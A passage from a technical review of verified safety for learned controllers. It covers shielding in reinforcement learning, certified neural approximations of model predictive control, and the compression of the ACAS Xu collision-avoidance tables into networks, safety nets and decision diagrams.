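Here ζ is the largest probability that the shield intervenes, and L limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change. Interventions slow learning because the network gets no useful feedback from steps where the program acts. The bound assumes a convex cost, as PROPEL's does, and it applies to the programs, whereas REVEL returns the combined policy.

The published proof of the new term drops a constant that doesn't shrink as interventions become rarer. The gap looks repairable because REVEL's approximate gradient leaves out only the steps where the program acts. The paper's assumptions bound each step's contribution, so the error is at most proportional to ζ.

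Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten control tasks and wrote a worst-case model for each by hand. They compared it with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with CPO, which is designed to keep violations below a limit. DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten tasks. The table gives the average number of violations per training run and the time REVEL spent on its network and its shields.

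| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL, network (minutes) | REVEL, shields (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 16 | 213 |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 22 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 | 1 |
| Obstacle in the path | 96 | 119 | 73 | 361 |
| Circuit around an obstacle | 4,956 | 22 | 73 | 265 |

REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven of the ten tasks. On four tasks, it beat a version that never updated its shield, two of them by a wide margin. In adaptive cruise control, for instance, the version with a fixed shield slowed down early, while REVEL closed the gap to the car ahead faster and still avoided a crash. The main drawback is the computation needed to build shields, which took 87% of the training time on average on eight of the ten tasks.

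### Repairing the program instead of shielding the network

A developer who deploys only a program needs no shield if the proof covers the whole task. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses failed proofs to improve decision trees until a proof succeeds. Its verifier follows sets of reachable states through the tree and the equations of motion. When a set violates the requirement, the verifier traces the violation back to an earlier region, and about half of the new training runs start in such regions.

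On cart-pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with the ten steps that Bastani and colleagues verified. None of the trees with near-maximal return was provably safe for 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27.

On a task where a car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley, 53 of 60 runs produced a tree that provably gets the car to the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Shields usually lack such a proof of progress, but the proof applies only when the tree itself controls the car.

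### When the environment model is uncertain

Many systems have no accurate environment model. The safety proofs for some shields from 2025 and 2026 account for this uncertainty. Feng and colleagues prove a shield safe for a family of models and narrow the family at run time. In one version of the train example, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown numbers. The shield assumes the weakest braking that its current bounds on θ and φ allow.

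Suppose the command is to brake at 1 metre per second squared. If θ is at least 0.8 and φ is at most 0.2, the train is guaranteed to brake at a rate of at least 0.6, so from 20 metres per second it stops within 333 metres. If later measurements show that θ is at least 0.95 and φ is at most 0.05, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.9 and the distance falls to 222 metres, so the train can safely accelerate for longer.

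Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues set a total allowed probability of failure, such as one in a million, and each new bound uses up part of it. The shield also prevents the agent from choosing measurements by their values, because the agent could otherwise keep only the favourable ones. The guarantee still depends on the equation having the right form and the noise following the stated distribution.

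*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities of a finite MDP from samples. It computes an interval for each probability so that, with 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true values. Its shield keeps the probability of a violation below a chosen limit for every MDP whose probabilities lie within these intervals.

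To do this, the shield must track the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and a risky action causes a failure 6% of the time. A shield that considers only future risk would allow the action every time, because the agent could act safely afterwards. Taking it four times would cause a failure with probability 1 − 0.94⁴, or 22%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead give the agent a risk budget. If the budget starts at 10%, the amount y left after one risky action must satisfy 0.06 + 0.94y ≤ 0.10, so y is at most 4.3%. The shield then blocks a second risky action, because its 6% risk exceeds the remaining budget.

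The shield provably blocks no policy that is safe throughout the learned model. As the data accumulates, the best return possible under the shield approaches the best return of any safe policy, though the learner isn't guaranteed to find such a policy. The method needs a simulator or earlier data, because the shield can't protect the agent while it collects the samples. With too few samples, the intervals can be so wide that no shield meets the limit. Shields that used single estimates instead of intervals worked with little data but often broke the limit.

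*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) learns a model of the environment and the policy at the same time. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not, and it usually recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield blocks actions whose risk is unknown, so the agent never collects the data that could show they are safe. To avoid this, the agent ignores the shield and picks a random action in 5% of steps, so violations can happen during training.

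On a task with a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, the final policy had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode without a shield and 0% with one. But shields that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead on these 100-step roads did not reduce the risk. On an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, even though the shield's threshold was 5%. When no action meets the threshold, this shield allows the actions closest to the safest one, and on the aircraft task it did so most of the time.

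Other methods replace the environment model with a critic, a learned function that estimates future risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a critic to estimate the probability that a sequence of actions will finish safely. Training was considerably safer than with shields that check one step at a time, and task performance was similar. The formal guarantees in *ProSh* (2025) depend on its critic's accuracy, and the theory focuses on deterministic environments. Proving that a neural network critic is accurate enough can be as hard as verifying the policy network directly.

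## Training networks to imitate verified controllers

A shield has to run alongside its network whenever the system operates. A network can run without a shield if it imitates a verified controller whose proof tolerates some error in the controller's output. The proof also covers the network as long as the network's output never differs from the controller's by more than the proof allows.

### Model predictive control as the teacher

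The usual teacher is model predictive control (MPC), which makes a new plan at every step:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Use the equations of motion to find the cheapest sequence of inputs for the next N steps that keeps every predicted state and input within its limits. The cost usually penalises distance from the target and effort.
3. Apply the first input, discard the rest of the plan and go back to step 1.

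The standard safety and stability proof requires every plan to end in a terminal region, an area around the target where a simple controller is known to be safe and stable. After the MPC applies the first input, the rest of the plan followed by one action of the simple controller is a valid plan for the next step. So if a valid plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. The new plan has a lower cost than the old one, by at least the cost of the step just taken. The lowest possible cost therefore keeps falling until the system reaches the target, so it serves as a Lyapunov function.

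A model predictive controller (MPC) solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) timed an MPC that has to choose a drone's thrust every 50 milliseconds. It took 42 milliseconds on average but up to 214, so it would sometimes miss its deadline. A network trained to imitate it never took more than 2 milliseconds.

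If the equations of motion are linear and the cost function is quadratic, engineers can compute the whole policy in advance as a table of regions, each with its own linear formula. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of state variables and limits. In *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, Fabiani and Goulart (2021) tried to compute such tables for six systems of masses connected by springs. Two tables needed 2,235 and 9,161 regions, and the computations for the other four had not finished after an hour.

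### The network's error as a disturbance

A network that imitates an MPC has the same effect as the MPC plus a disturbance that shifts each input slightly. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018) uses this fact in three steps:

1. Choose a limit ε and design an MPC that stays safe and stable even if every input is wrong by up to ε.
2. Train a network on the MPC's answers.
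3. Check that the network's output is never more than ε from the MPC's.

A system with one state variable shows why this works. Let x be the state, u the input and x⁺ = 1.2x + u the next state. Without any input, x grows by 20% per step. The teacher u = −0.7x gives x⁺ = 0.5x, which halves the distance to the target, 0, at every step. A network that imitates this teacher with an error e gives

x⁺ = 0.5x + e, where |e| ≤ ε.

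Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1. From any state in that interval, the next state is at most 0.5 + ε from zero, so x stays inside if ε ≤ 0.5. The interval is then an inductive invariant for every network that meets this limit.

The network's guarantee about settling is weaker than the teacher's. After k steps, the distance from zero is at most 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + ε(1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The series sums to 2, so the state is only guaranteed to settle within 2ε of zero. With ε = 0.1 and a start at 1, the largest possible distances are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25, and they approach 0.2. With the network u = −0.7x + 0.1, the state does settle at 0.2.

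The 2ε bound holds for runs of any length because each step halves the effect of all earlier errors. In the H·ε bound for the drones, errors add up over the whole run instead.

### Why the error has to shrink near the target

For x to converge to 0 exactly, the error has to shrink as x does. If |e| ≤ L|x|, then |x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + L)|x|, and x converges to 0 whenever L < 0.5.

A network that is exactly right at the target can still push nearby states away from it. Suppose the error is 0.6x near zero and levels off at ±0.1. The network is correct at x = 0 and never wrong by more than 0.1, but close to zero x⁺ = 1.1x. A state of 0.01 moves away from the target and ends up near 0.2.

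A proof can combine the two kinds of limit on the error. If the error is at most 0.1 everywhere, any state between −1 and 1 comes within 0.25 of zero in four steps. If the error is also at most 0.3|x| for every state x within 0.25 of zero, each further step brings the state at least 20% closer to zero.

Another solution is to stop using the network near the target. In *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that their network brings the system close to the target, but not that the system reaches it. Switching to a simple linear controller inside the terminal region around the target makes the system fully stable, although they warn that the switch may cause a brief jolt.

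### Why a small average error proves nothing

Training usually minimises the average error, but the proof needs a limit on the largest error. Suppose a network copies u = −0.7x exactly, except that it outputs 0.5 for states between 0.500 and 0.502. Its average error over states from −1 to 1 is only 0.00085. But a run that starts at 1 moves to 0.5, where the network outputs 0.5 instead of −0.35, and then to 1.1, which is outside the safe interval.

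R², a common measure of fit, is the share of the variation in the teacher's output that the copy reproduces. It is 0.996 for this faulty network. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, trained two networks to swing up a pendulum, with R² values of 0.985 and 0.992. Both got the pendulum upright, but they broke a limit at 47% and 40% of the points on a simulated run.

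### Exact bounds for linear systems

The earlier error bounds between two networks can't be used directly, because this teacher is an optimisation problem. For linear systems, Fabiani and Goulart compute the worst-case error with mixed-integer optimisation, which handles both yes-or-no variables and ordinary numbers. The solver has to consider the two cases for each ReLU and whether each limit in the MPC's problem restricts the plan. Once these choices are fixed, both outputs are linear functions of the state, so their largest difference is easy to find. The solver searches the combinations, ruling out many at a time.

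They apply two tests. The first checks whether the worst-case error is small enough to prove that the system settles near the target. The second uses the error's Lipschitz constant near the target, which corresponds to L in the scalar example. The table gives their results for the six systems of masses.

| System | Worst-case error | Must be below | Lipschitz constant of the error | Must be below |
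|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.283 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| E | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| F | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

All six networks passed the first test, and C and F failed the second. Passing both proves full stability only if the network's output has no error at the target. For example, the network −0.7x + 0.1 never reaches the target, even though its error is constant and therefore has a Lipschitz constant of zero. An engineer can prevent this by correcting the network's output at the target.

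The first test is lenient. Inputs in these systems lie between −1 and 1, so a network that always outputs 0 has an error of at most 1 and would pass in systems A and B. This makes sense because the springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without any control, which also makes these systems easy examples. Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the quantities in the tests numerically, so the limits are less certain than the errors.

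Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Their method also works for activation functions other than ReLU, but it gives an upper bound instead of the exact error:

(difference in output)² ≤ γₓ·‖x‖² + γ.

Only the first term shrinks as the state approaches the target. In the paper's example, γ was zero for every network, which is the form full stability needs, but the paper leaves the stability proof to future work. The bounds were fairly tight for small networks and loosened as the networks grew. A related program works in the opposite direction, designing an MPC that stays as close as possible to a given network.

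### Dense sampling for nonlinear systems

With nonlinear equations of motion, the MPC's output is no longer made up of linear pieces, and the exact method doesn't apply. The certified training that Alsmeier and colleagues published in October 2026 relies on closely spaced training examples. Take any state, and let δ be its largest possible distance from the nearest training state. Moving to that training state changes the MPC's output by at most L_MPC·δ and the network's by at most L_NN·δ, where the two constants are their Lipschitz constants. If the two outputs differ by at most ε_D at every training state, then everywhere

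error ≤ ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN)·δ.

In the scalar example, L_MPC is 0.7. Suppose L_NN is 0.8 and the network fits every training state to within 0.05. Keeping the error below 0.2 requires δ to be at most 0.1, so ten evenly spaced training states are enough to cover the interval from −1 to 1. Keeping it below 0.1 requires 30 states.

The main test was a chemical reactor in which the controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed. Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the input's range. With L_MPC = 3.15, L_NN = 3.5 and ε_D = 0.01, the formula gives δ = 0.006, which required 6.4 million training examples. In 16,000 test decisions, the error never exceeded 0.0009 and no concentration left its limits. The network took an average of 0.59 milliseconds per decision, compared with 20.7 for the MPC.

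The certificate depends on two assumptions that the experiment doesn't prove. The first is that the estimate of L_MPC isn't too low. A calculation on the weights gives a guaranteed upper limit for L_NN, but L_MPC is estimated from the MPC's slope at 10,000 states, and the slope could be steeper elsewhere. The error bound would still hold if L_MPC were as high as 4.6, because the network fitted the training states to within 0.0014 instead of the permitted 0.01.

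The second assumption is needed because a nonlinear MPC can switch abruptly to a very different plan when the state changes slightly, and no Lipschitz constant applies across such a jump. The theorem requires a training state that is nearby and on the same side of any jump. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that spacing the training states closely can't ensure this on its own.

The main practical obstacle is the number of examples. At 20.7 milliseconds per solution, computing the MPC's answers for the reactor would take about 37 hours on one processor thread. The number of examples grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so a system with eight state variables instead of four would need roughly 40 trillion examples at the same spacing. A smoother network needs fewer examples. In the 2025 pendulum study, Alsmeier and colleagues trained one network to match the slope of the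 MPC's output as well as its value, and penalised large weights. Its Lipschitz constant was 208, compared with 384 for an ordinarily trained network.

### Statistical bounds

Random testing does not require Lipschitz constants for the policies, but it allows some runs to exceed the error limit. Yu and colleagues set this limit at 0.00026, for inputs between −2 and 2. They ran their network from 100,000 random starting points and compared its plan with the MPC's at every step. The error stayed within the limit throughout 90.95% of the runs.

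They used the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a tighter bound when the results vary little, to turn this share into a guarantee. With 99.999% confidence, the true share is at least 90.47%. Hoeffding's inequality, which the 2018 method used, gives 90.17%. With 1,000 starts, the two bounds are 84.2% and 83.6%, so the improvement is still small.

This certificate leaves up to 9.5% of starts uncovered, although the network may be safe from those too. Yu and colleagues also simulated 500,000 runs with the switch to the linear controller, and all of them reached the target without breaking a limit. At the same confidence level, this means that fewer than 0.003% of starts fail. Each simulation can stop once the run enters the terminal region, where the linear controller's own proof applies. As with the drones, direct testing gives much stronger evidence than closeness to a verified policy.

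### Bounding the cost instead of the error

Two very different plans can cost almost the same, so a network may control a system well without staying close to the MPC's inputs. The other paper from November 2026, *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* by Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), therefore compares costs. If the network's plan satisfies all the limits, stability follows from a bound on its extra cost:

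cost of the network's plan − lowest possible cost ≤ η·(distance from target)² + β.

If β is zero and η is small enough, the system converges to the target. If β is positive but small compared with the region the proof covers, the system settles near the target.

In a test with two connected water tanks, the network's plans satisfied all the limits in 38.6% of the states where the MPC had a solution. A run-time correction, which adjusts the plan in up to ten rounds of convex optimisation, raised this to 99.92%. With the correction, a decision took 1.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 140 milliseconds for the MPC.

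Wang and colleagues bound the extra cost by dividing the starting states into smaller and smaller regions. Their lower bound on the lowest possible cost is sound, but they estimate the cost of the network's plans from 165 samples per region. With 99% confidence, the bound on the extra cost holds for 95% of the states in a region. They say this doesn't by itself prove stability, because the bound may fail in the other 5%, and a run passes through many states. After 200 rounds, the bound on β was zero over much of the area and positive mainly near the target, the region that determines whether the system is fully stable.

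| Method | Equations of motion | State variables | Network | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer optimisation (Fabiani and Goulart) | Linear | 4 to 8 | 41 to 73 neurons | Finding the worst error took up to 35 minutes, and more inputs slow it sharply |
| Semidefinite programming (Drummond and colleagues) | Linear | 2 | 3 to 100 neurons | Bounds loosen as the network grows |
| Dense sampling (Alsmeier and colleagues) | Nonlinear | 4 | 96 neurons | 6.4 million examples and an estimated L_MPC |
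| Random test runs (Yu and colleagues) | Nonlinear | 2 | 8 hidden layers | Covers about 90% of starts |
| Cost bounds (Wang and colleagues) | Nonlinear | 2 | 200 neurons | Allows exceptions in every region |

### What the safety margin costs

A teacher that has to tolerate the network's errors can't use the system's full input range. Suppose the input in the scalar example can't exceed 0.7 in either direction. A perfect controller can then keep x bounded from any start up to 3.5, because 1.2 × 3.5 − 0.7 = 3.5. If the network's output can differ from the teacher's by up to 0.1, the teacher must keep its inputs within 0.6 so that the network never exceeds 0.7. In the worst case the network then applies an input of only 0.5, which keeps x bounded from starts up to 2.5.

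Clipping the network's output reduces this loss. The teacher can then use the full 0.7, since clipping cuts any larger network output back to 0.7. The weakest push is now 0.6, and the system stays bounded from any starting state up to 3. Clipping never increases the error, because the teacher's own output is always within the limits.

Limits on the state can be more restrictive. The MPC in Alsmeier and colleagues' method has to keep each predicted state far enough from its limits to allow for all the errors up to that step. This margin doesn't account for later corrections, so in the scalar example it is ε(1 + 1.2 + … + 1.2ⁿ⁻¹) after n steps. With ε = 0.1, it is 0.22 after two steps and 0.74 after five. After seven it is 1.29, which leaves no allowed state between −1 and 1, even though the teacher's corrections would keep the accumulated error below 0.2.

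For the drone, the margin at the end of a 30-step plan reduces the usable range of altitudes by 31% and of speeds by 37%. For the reactor, the margin at the last planned step before the terminal region takes up about a quarter of each concentration's range. Much of this margin may be unnecessary, since the largest error in the reactor tests was less than a fiftieth of the error the design allowed. Alsmeier and colleagues suggest that planning with a built-in feedback correction could slow the margin's growth, but only under further assumptions.

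A stricter limit on the error sacrifices fewer starting points but requires more training. With a limit of 0.00026, Yu and colleagues lost only 95 starting points from a fine grid over the whole state space. But they needed six million examples and a much larger network than the reactor's, even though their system had half as many state variables.

### What the network loses

Unlike the MPC's plans, the network's are not optimal for the MPC's model and planning horizon, but the loss can be tiny. In Fabiani and Goulart's tests, the networks' average extra cost ranged from about one part in ten million to one in ten thousand, even for the two networks that failed the second stability test. These figures compare each network with its teacher, so they don't include what the teacher loses by keeping a safety margin.

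An MPC can hold a temperature exactly at its maximum, which is often the most profitable place to run a process. A network that imitates it would exceed the maximum whenever its errors raised the temperature, so the engineer has to choose a teacher that keeps the temperature further below the maximum.

An MPC solver can also report that no valid plan exists, whereas a network returns a control input for any state, including states outside the region that the proof covers. An engineer can change one of the MPC's limits by editing a number, but this changes the teacher that the network imitates, so the reactor's network would need another several million training examples.

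## Compressing a collision-avoidance table into networks

Unlike an MPC, which a network has to match in infinitely many states, a lookup table has a finite number of entries, so a computer can compare a network with every one of them. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers compressed its table into neural networks, proved some properties of the networks, and then found that aircraft following them could still collide.

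### The table

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft (the ownship) once a second on how to avoid another (the intruder). It has five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second). Its designers modelled encounters as an MDP with imperfect sensors and solved it by dynamic programming, which calculates the long-term score of each action in a state from the scores of the states that can follow.

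The table has seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing entries where the scores vary smoothly shrinks it by a factor of 180, to 120 million grid points with five scores each. That is still over 2 GB, but older certified avionics could hold only about 120 MB.

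A state between grid points gets the scores of the nearest grid point. Because the sensors are noisy, the system averages the scores over several possible states before it picks an advisory. A replacement for the table therefore has to reproduce both the scores and the best advisory.

### Forty-five small networks

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) proposed replacing the table with one network of about 600,000 parameters. The network took up 2.4 MB, and its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of the grid points. Decision trees of up to 100 MB differed from the table at more than 6%.

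The two best scores in a state are often close, so a small error can change the advisory. Networks trained to minimise ordinary squared error kept only 72–74% of the table's turn advisories. The researchers then penalised errors more heavily when they lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, which increased the share to 90–94%.

The single network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Only one runs for any given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table. All 45 together take up less than 3 MB.

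In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.0001472 with the table and 0.0001451 with the final networks, so the networks were about as safe as the table on average. The simulations included sensor noise, so they don't show whether a near-collision came from the policy or from bad measurements.

### Ten properties of single outputs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, tested ten properties on a set of 45 networks. Each property covers a region of inputs.

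| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violations |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
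| 7. Large vertical separation: the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advisory is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violation |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 each | Proved |

Katz and colleagues considered the violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. They also acknowledged that their solver uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.

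Even a correct proof of all ten properties would not rule out a collision, because each property concerns one output and none of the proofs includes the motion of the aircraft. For example, a network that always turned towards an intruder directly ahead would satisfy property 3.

### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They assumed the best case for the networks, with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory immediately and exactly, an intruder that flies straight, and constant speeds for both aircraft. They defined a collision as the aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. In every run, the aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, beyond the system's range.

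Following every possible start forwards would take a lot of computation, so their method starts from the collisions:

1. Divide all collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading. For each cell, consider every advisory that could have come last.
2. Compute the exact set of states one second earlier. This is possible because the equations of motion are linear for a fixed turn rate and can be run in reverse.
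3. Divide that set along a grid and run the appropriate network once for each grid cell. Keep only the parts where the network gives the advisory assumed in step 1.
4. Go back another second from the parts that remain. If none remain, no run can end in that collision. If a part lies beyond the system's range, a run that starts there ends in a collision.

The result applies to a modified system that rounds each state to the grid before running the network. When Bak and Tran find a collision in this system, they replay it with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, the researchers make the grid finer and try again. They prove that this process ends with either a safety proof for a rounded system or a real collision in the original one. The method only requires running the networks, so it works for networks of any size or design.

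The first attempt divided the collisions into 1,267,200 cells and usually found a collision in the original system in under a minute. The paper describes four collisions in detail:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | What happened | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship began turning as soon as the intruder came into range, but they still collided | The system's range is too short |
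| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path and turned back into it | None given |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship kept turning right until the collision | The right turns in the last few seconds |
| 111 | 390 | The advisory changed from "weak left" to "strong right" 17 seconds before the collision | The bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees |

The second case is the most worrying because, given the published starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away if the ownship had flown straight. In the first case, a longer range might have helped, but the available advisories were enough to avoid the collision. The networks mostly advised a weak right turn, which took the ownship across the intruder's path. A continuous strong right turn from the first advisory would have kept the ownship about 2,500 feet from that path.

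Random testing rarely finds such cases. Simulations averaged 17 collisions per 1.5 million runs with both aircraft at the same altitude, and 0.07 with different starting altitudes. In 150 million same-altitude runs, the slowest intruder in any collision flew at 928 feet per second, compared with 390 in the fourth case.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, at all intruder speeds up to 1,200. The proof used 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes. At ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000, they found the third collision in the table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the ACAS Xu standards assume a maximum ground speed of 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second. Almost the whole proved range lies above that speed, so the proof has little practical use.

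The rounded system was also safe when the ownship flew at exactly 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, and proving this took a minute. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) had analysed a simpler system with smaller networks at the same speeds. Its forward analysis took 227 processor-hours, but it can also allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilots who respond slowly.

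### Did compression cause the collisions?

Bak and Tran show that the compressed system is unsafe. They didn't run the original table, so they can't tell whether compression made it unsafe.

The details of the collisions suggest different causes. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction, so the table should give nearly the same scores for both, but a network receives them as opposite extremes of an input. If the jump in bearing caused the fourth collision, compression is the likely source. The system's range comes from the table, so if the range caused the first collision, the table would probably have failed too.

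*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) checks the ten properties on the ACAS Xu tables themselves. The tables violate property 7 when the previous advisory was a weak turn, and property 5 when it was a right turn. They satisfy property 8, which one of the networks violates. This suggests that the tables already contain faults and that compression can add others.

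The comparison is not exact, though. Boniol and colleagues used five tables with about 90 million states each, while the networks were trained on a table with 120 million in total. They also checked only grid points, while Katz and colleagues checked every input in a region, so the violation of property 8 could lie between grid points. Boniol and colleagues also report violations of properties 1 and 2, but those properties concern scores, which their method doesn't store, so they can't have checked the original versions. Violating a property also doesn't necessarily mean that the aircraft would collide.

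The published evidence therefore can't show whether the table or the compression caused the collisions. Running the table from the four published starting states would answer this for those cases.

Boniol and colleagues also compared five of the networks with their tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92–99% of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where the advisory was a turn. The difference between the tables may partly explain the gap from the 90–94% reported earlier.

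### Storing the network's mistakes

Engineers can make the compressed system match the table exactly without knowing what caused the collisions. They compare the network with the table everywhere and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. At run time, the system looks up the current state in these stored entries, called a safety net, and runs the network only if it finds nothing. Like a shield, a safety net overrides the network, but it does so whenever the network would differ from the table, whether or not the difference is dangerous.

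*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, built for aircraft at the same altitude and one pair of speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second. The grid values of distance, bearing and heading divide the remaining states into 304,000 boxes. A box passes if every advisory the network can give anywhere inside it is one the table gives for that box. A fast bound-propagation tool settled many boxes, and slower solvers needed two days or more for the rest. Covering all speeds would require about 37 billion boxes.

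In an August 2026 study, Christensen and colleagues compared networks and tables only at grid points, which let them cover every entry. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second.

| | Damour and colleagues | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before correction | 95.4% and 95.8% (two designs) | 99.65% | 97.77% |
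| Unit of comparison for the safety net | 304,000 boxes | 2.2 million grid points | 36.5 million grid points |
| Size of the networks | 122 to 218 MB | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 39 to 162 kB | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The 2026 networks show higher agreement partly because they learned only which advisory is best, while the two 2021 designs had to reproduce all the scores. The tables also differ, so the percentages don't show which method is better.

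Christensen and colleagues report that their combined systems, which pair networks with safety nets, are almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the original for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. The original here is a 4 GiB table for the full ACAS X system, not the much smaller HCAS and VCAS tables that the networks replaced. The simplest exact alternative, storing one advisory per grid point at one byte each, would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. The combined systems are larger, at 4.8 MiB and 222.8 MiB.

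A more compact storage format could reduce the VCAS system to about 20 MiB, but the HCAS networks alone are larger than 2.1 MiB. Compression might be more useful for a full-scale table, which Christensen and colleagues estimate would have about 1.2 billion states per subsystem. They warn that the sizes they report don't predict the size of a production system.

### Grid points and boxes

Suppose the table has entries for distances of 10,000 and 11,000 feet and gives "strong left" at both. A network could match the table at both distances but output "clear of conflict" at 10,500 feet. Comparing the network with the table only at grid points would miss this error, but checking the whole region between them would catch it.

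Christensen and colleagues deal with this by rounding each state to the nearest grid point before consulting the stored entries or the network. The network then never runs at 10,500 feet, and the combined system gives the same advisory as a table with nearest-point lookup. The guarantee would no longer hold if an engineer removed the rounding to get smoother advice.

It is unclear whether rounding reproduces the original system between grid points, because Julian and colleagues describe nearest-point lookup, while Christensen and colleagues write that the original blends the scores of neighbouring points.

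The box check covers the states between grid points without rounding, but it can allow more than one advisory in a box. If the table gives "weak left" at one corner and "strong left" at another, the network may output either anywhere inside the box. The table gave a single advisory in 87% of the boxes. The others lie on the boundaries between advisories, where the exact choice may matter most.

### An exact copy without a network

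In an April 2026 paper, Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without approximation. They used binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees where each test reads one bit of the input. When two branches would continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once, and both branches lead to it.

Six of the seven inputs, each written as its position on the grid, take up 30 bits in total. The seventh, the previous advisory, determines which of the five diagrams to use. The positions are written in Gray code, so neighbouring positions differ by a single bit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this encoding lets the diagrams share more branches. Reordering the tests reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The researchers converted the diagrams to C code and checked the code against every table entry.

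| Form | Memory per table | Average time on a desktop | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs |
| Networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs |
| Networks with safety net | At least 65 MB (earlier estimate) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | 0.5 µs | 2,640 µs |

The diagrams are larger than the networks alone but much smaller than the estimate for networks with a safety net. On a small embedded computer, a decision took 7 microseconds on average with a diagram and 514 with a network. Both times are far below the one second between advisories, so the memory savings matter more than the speed.

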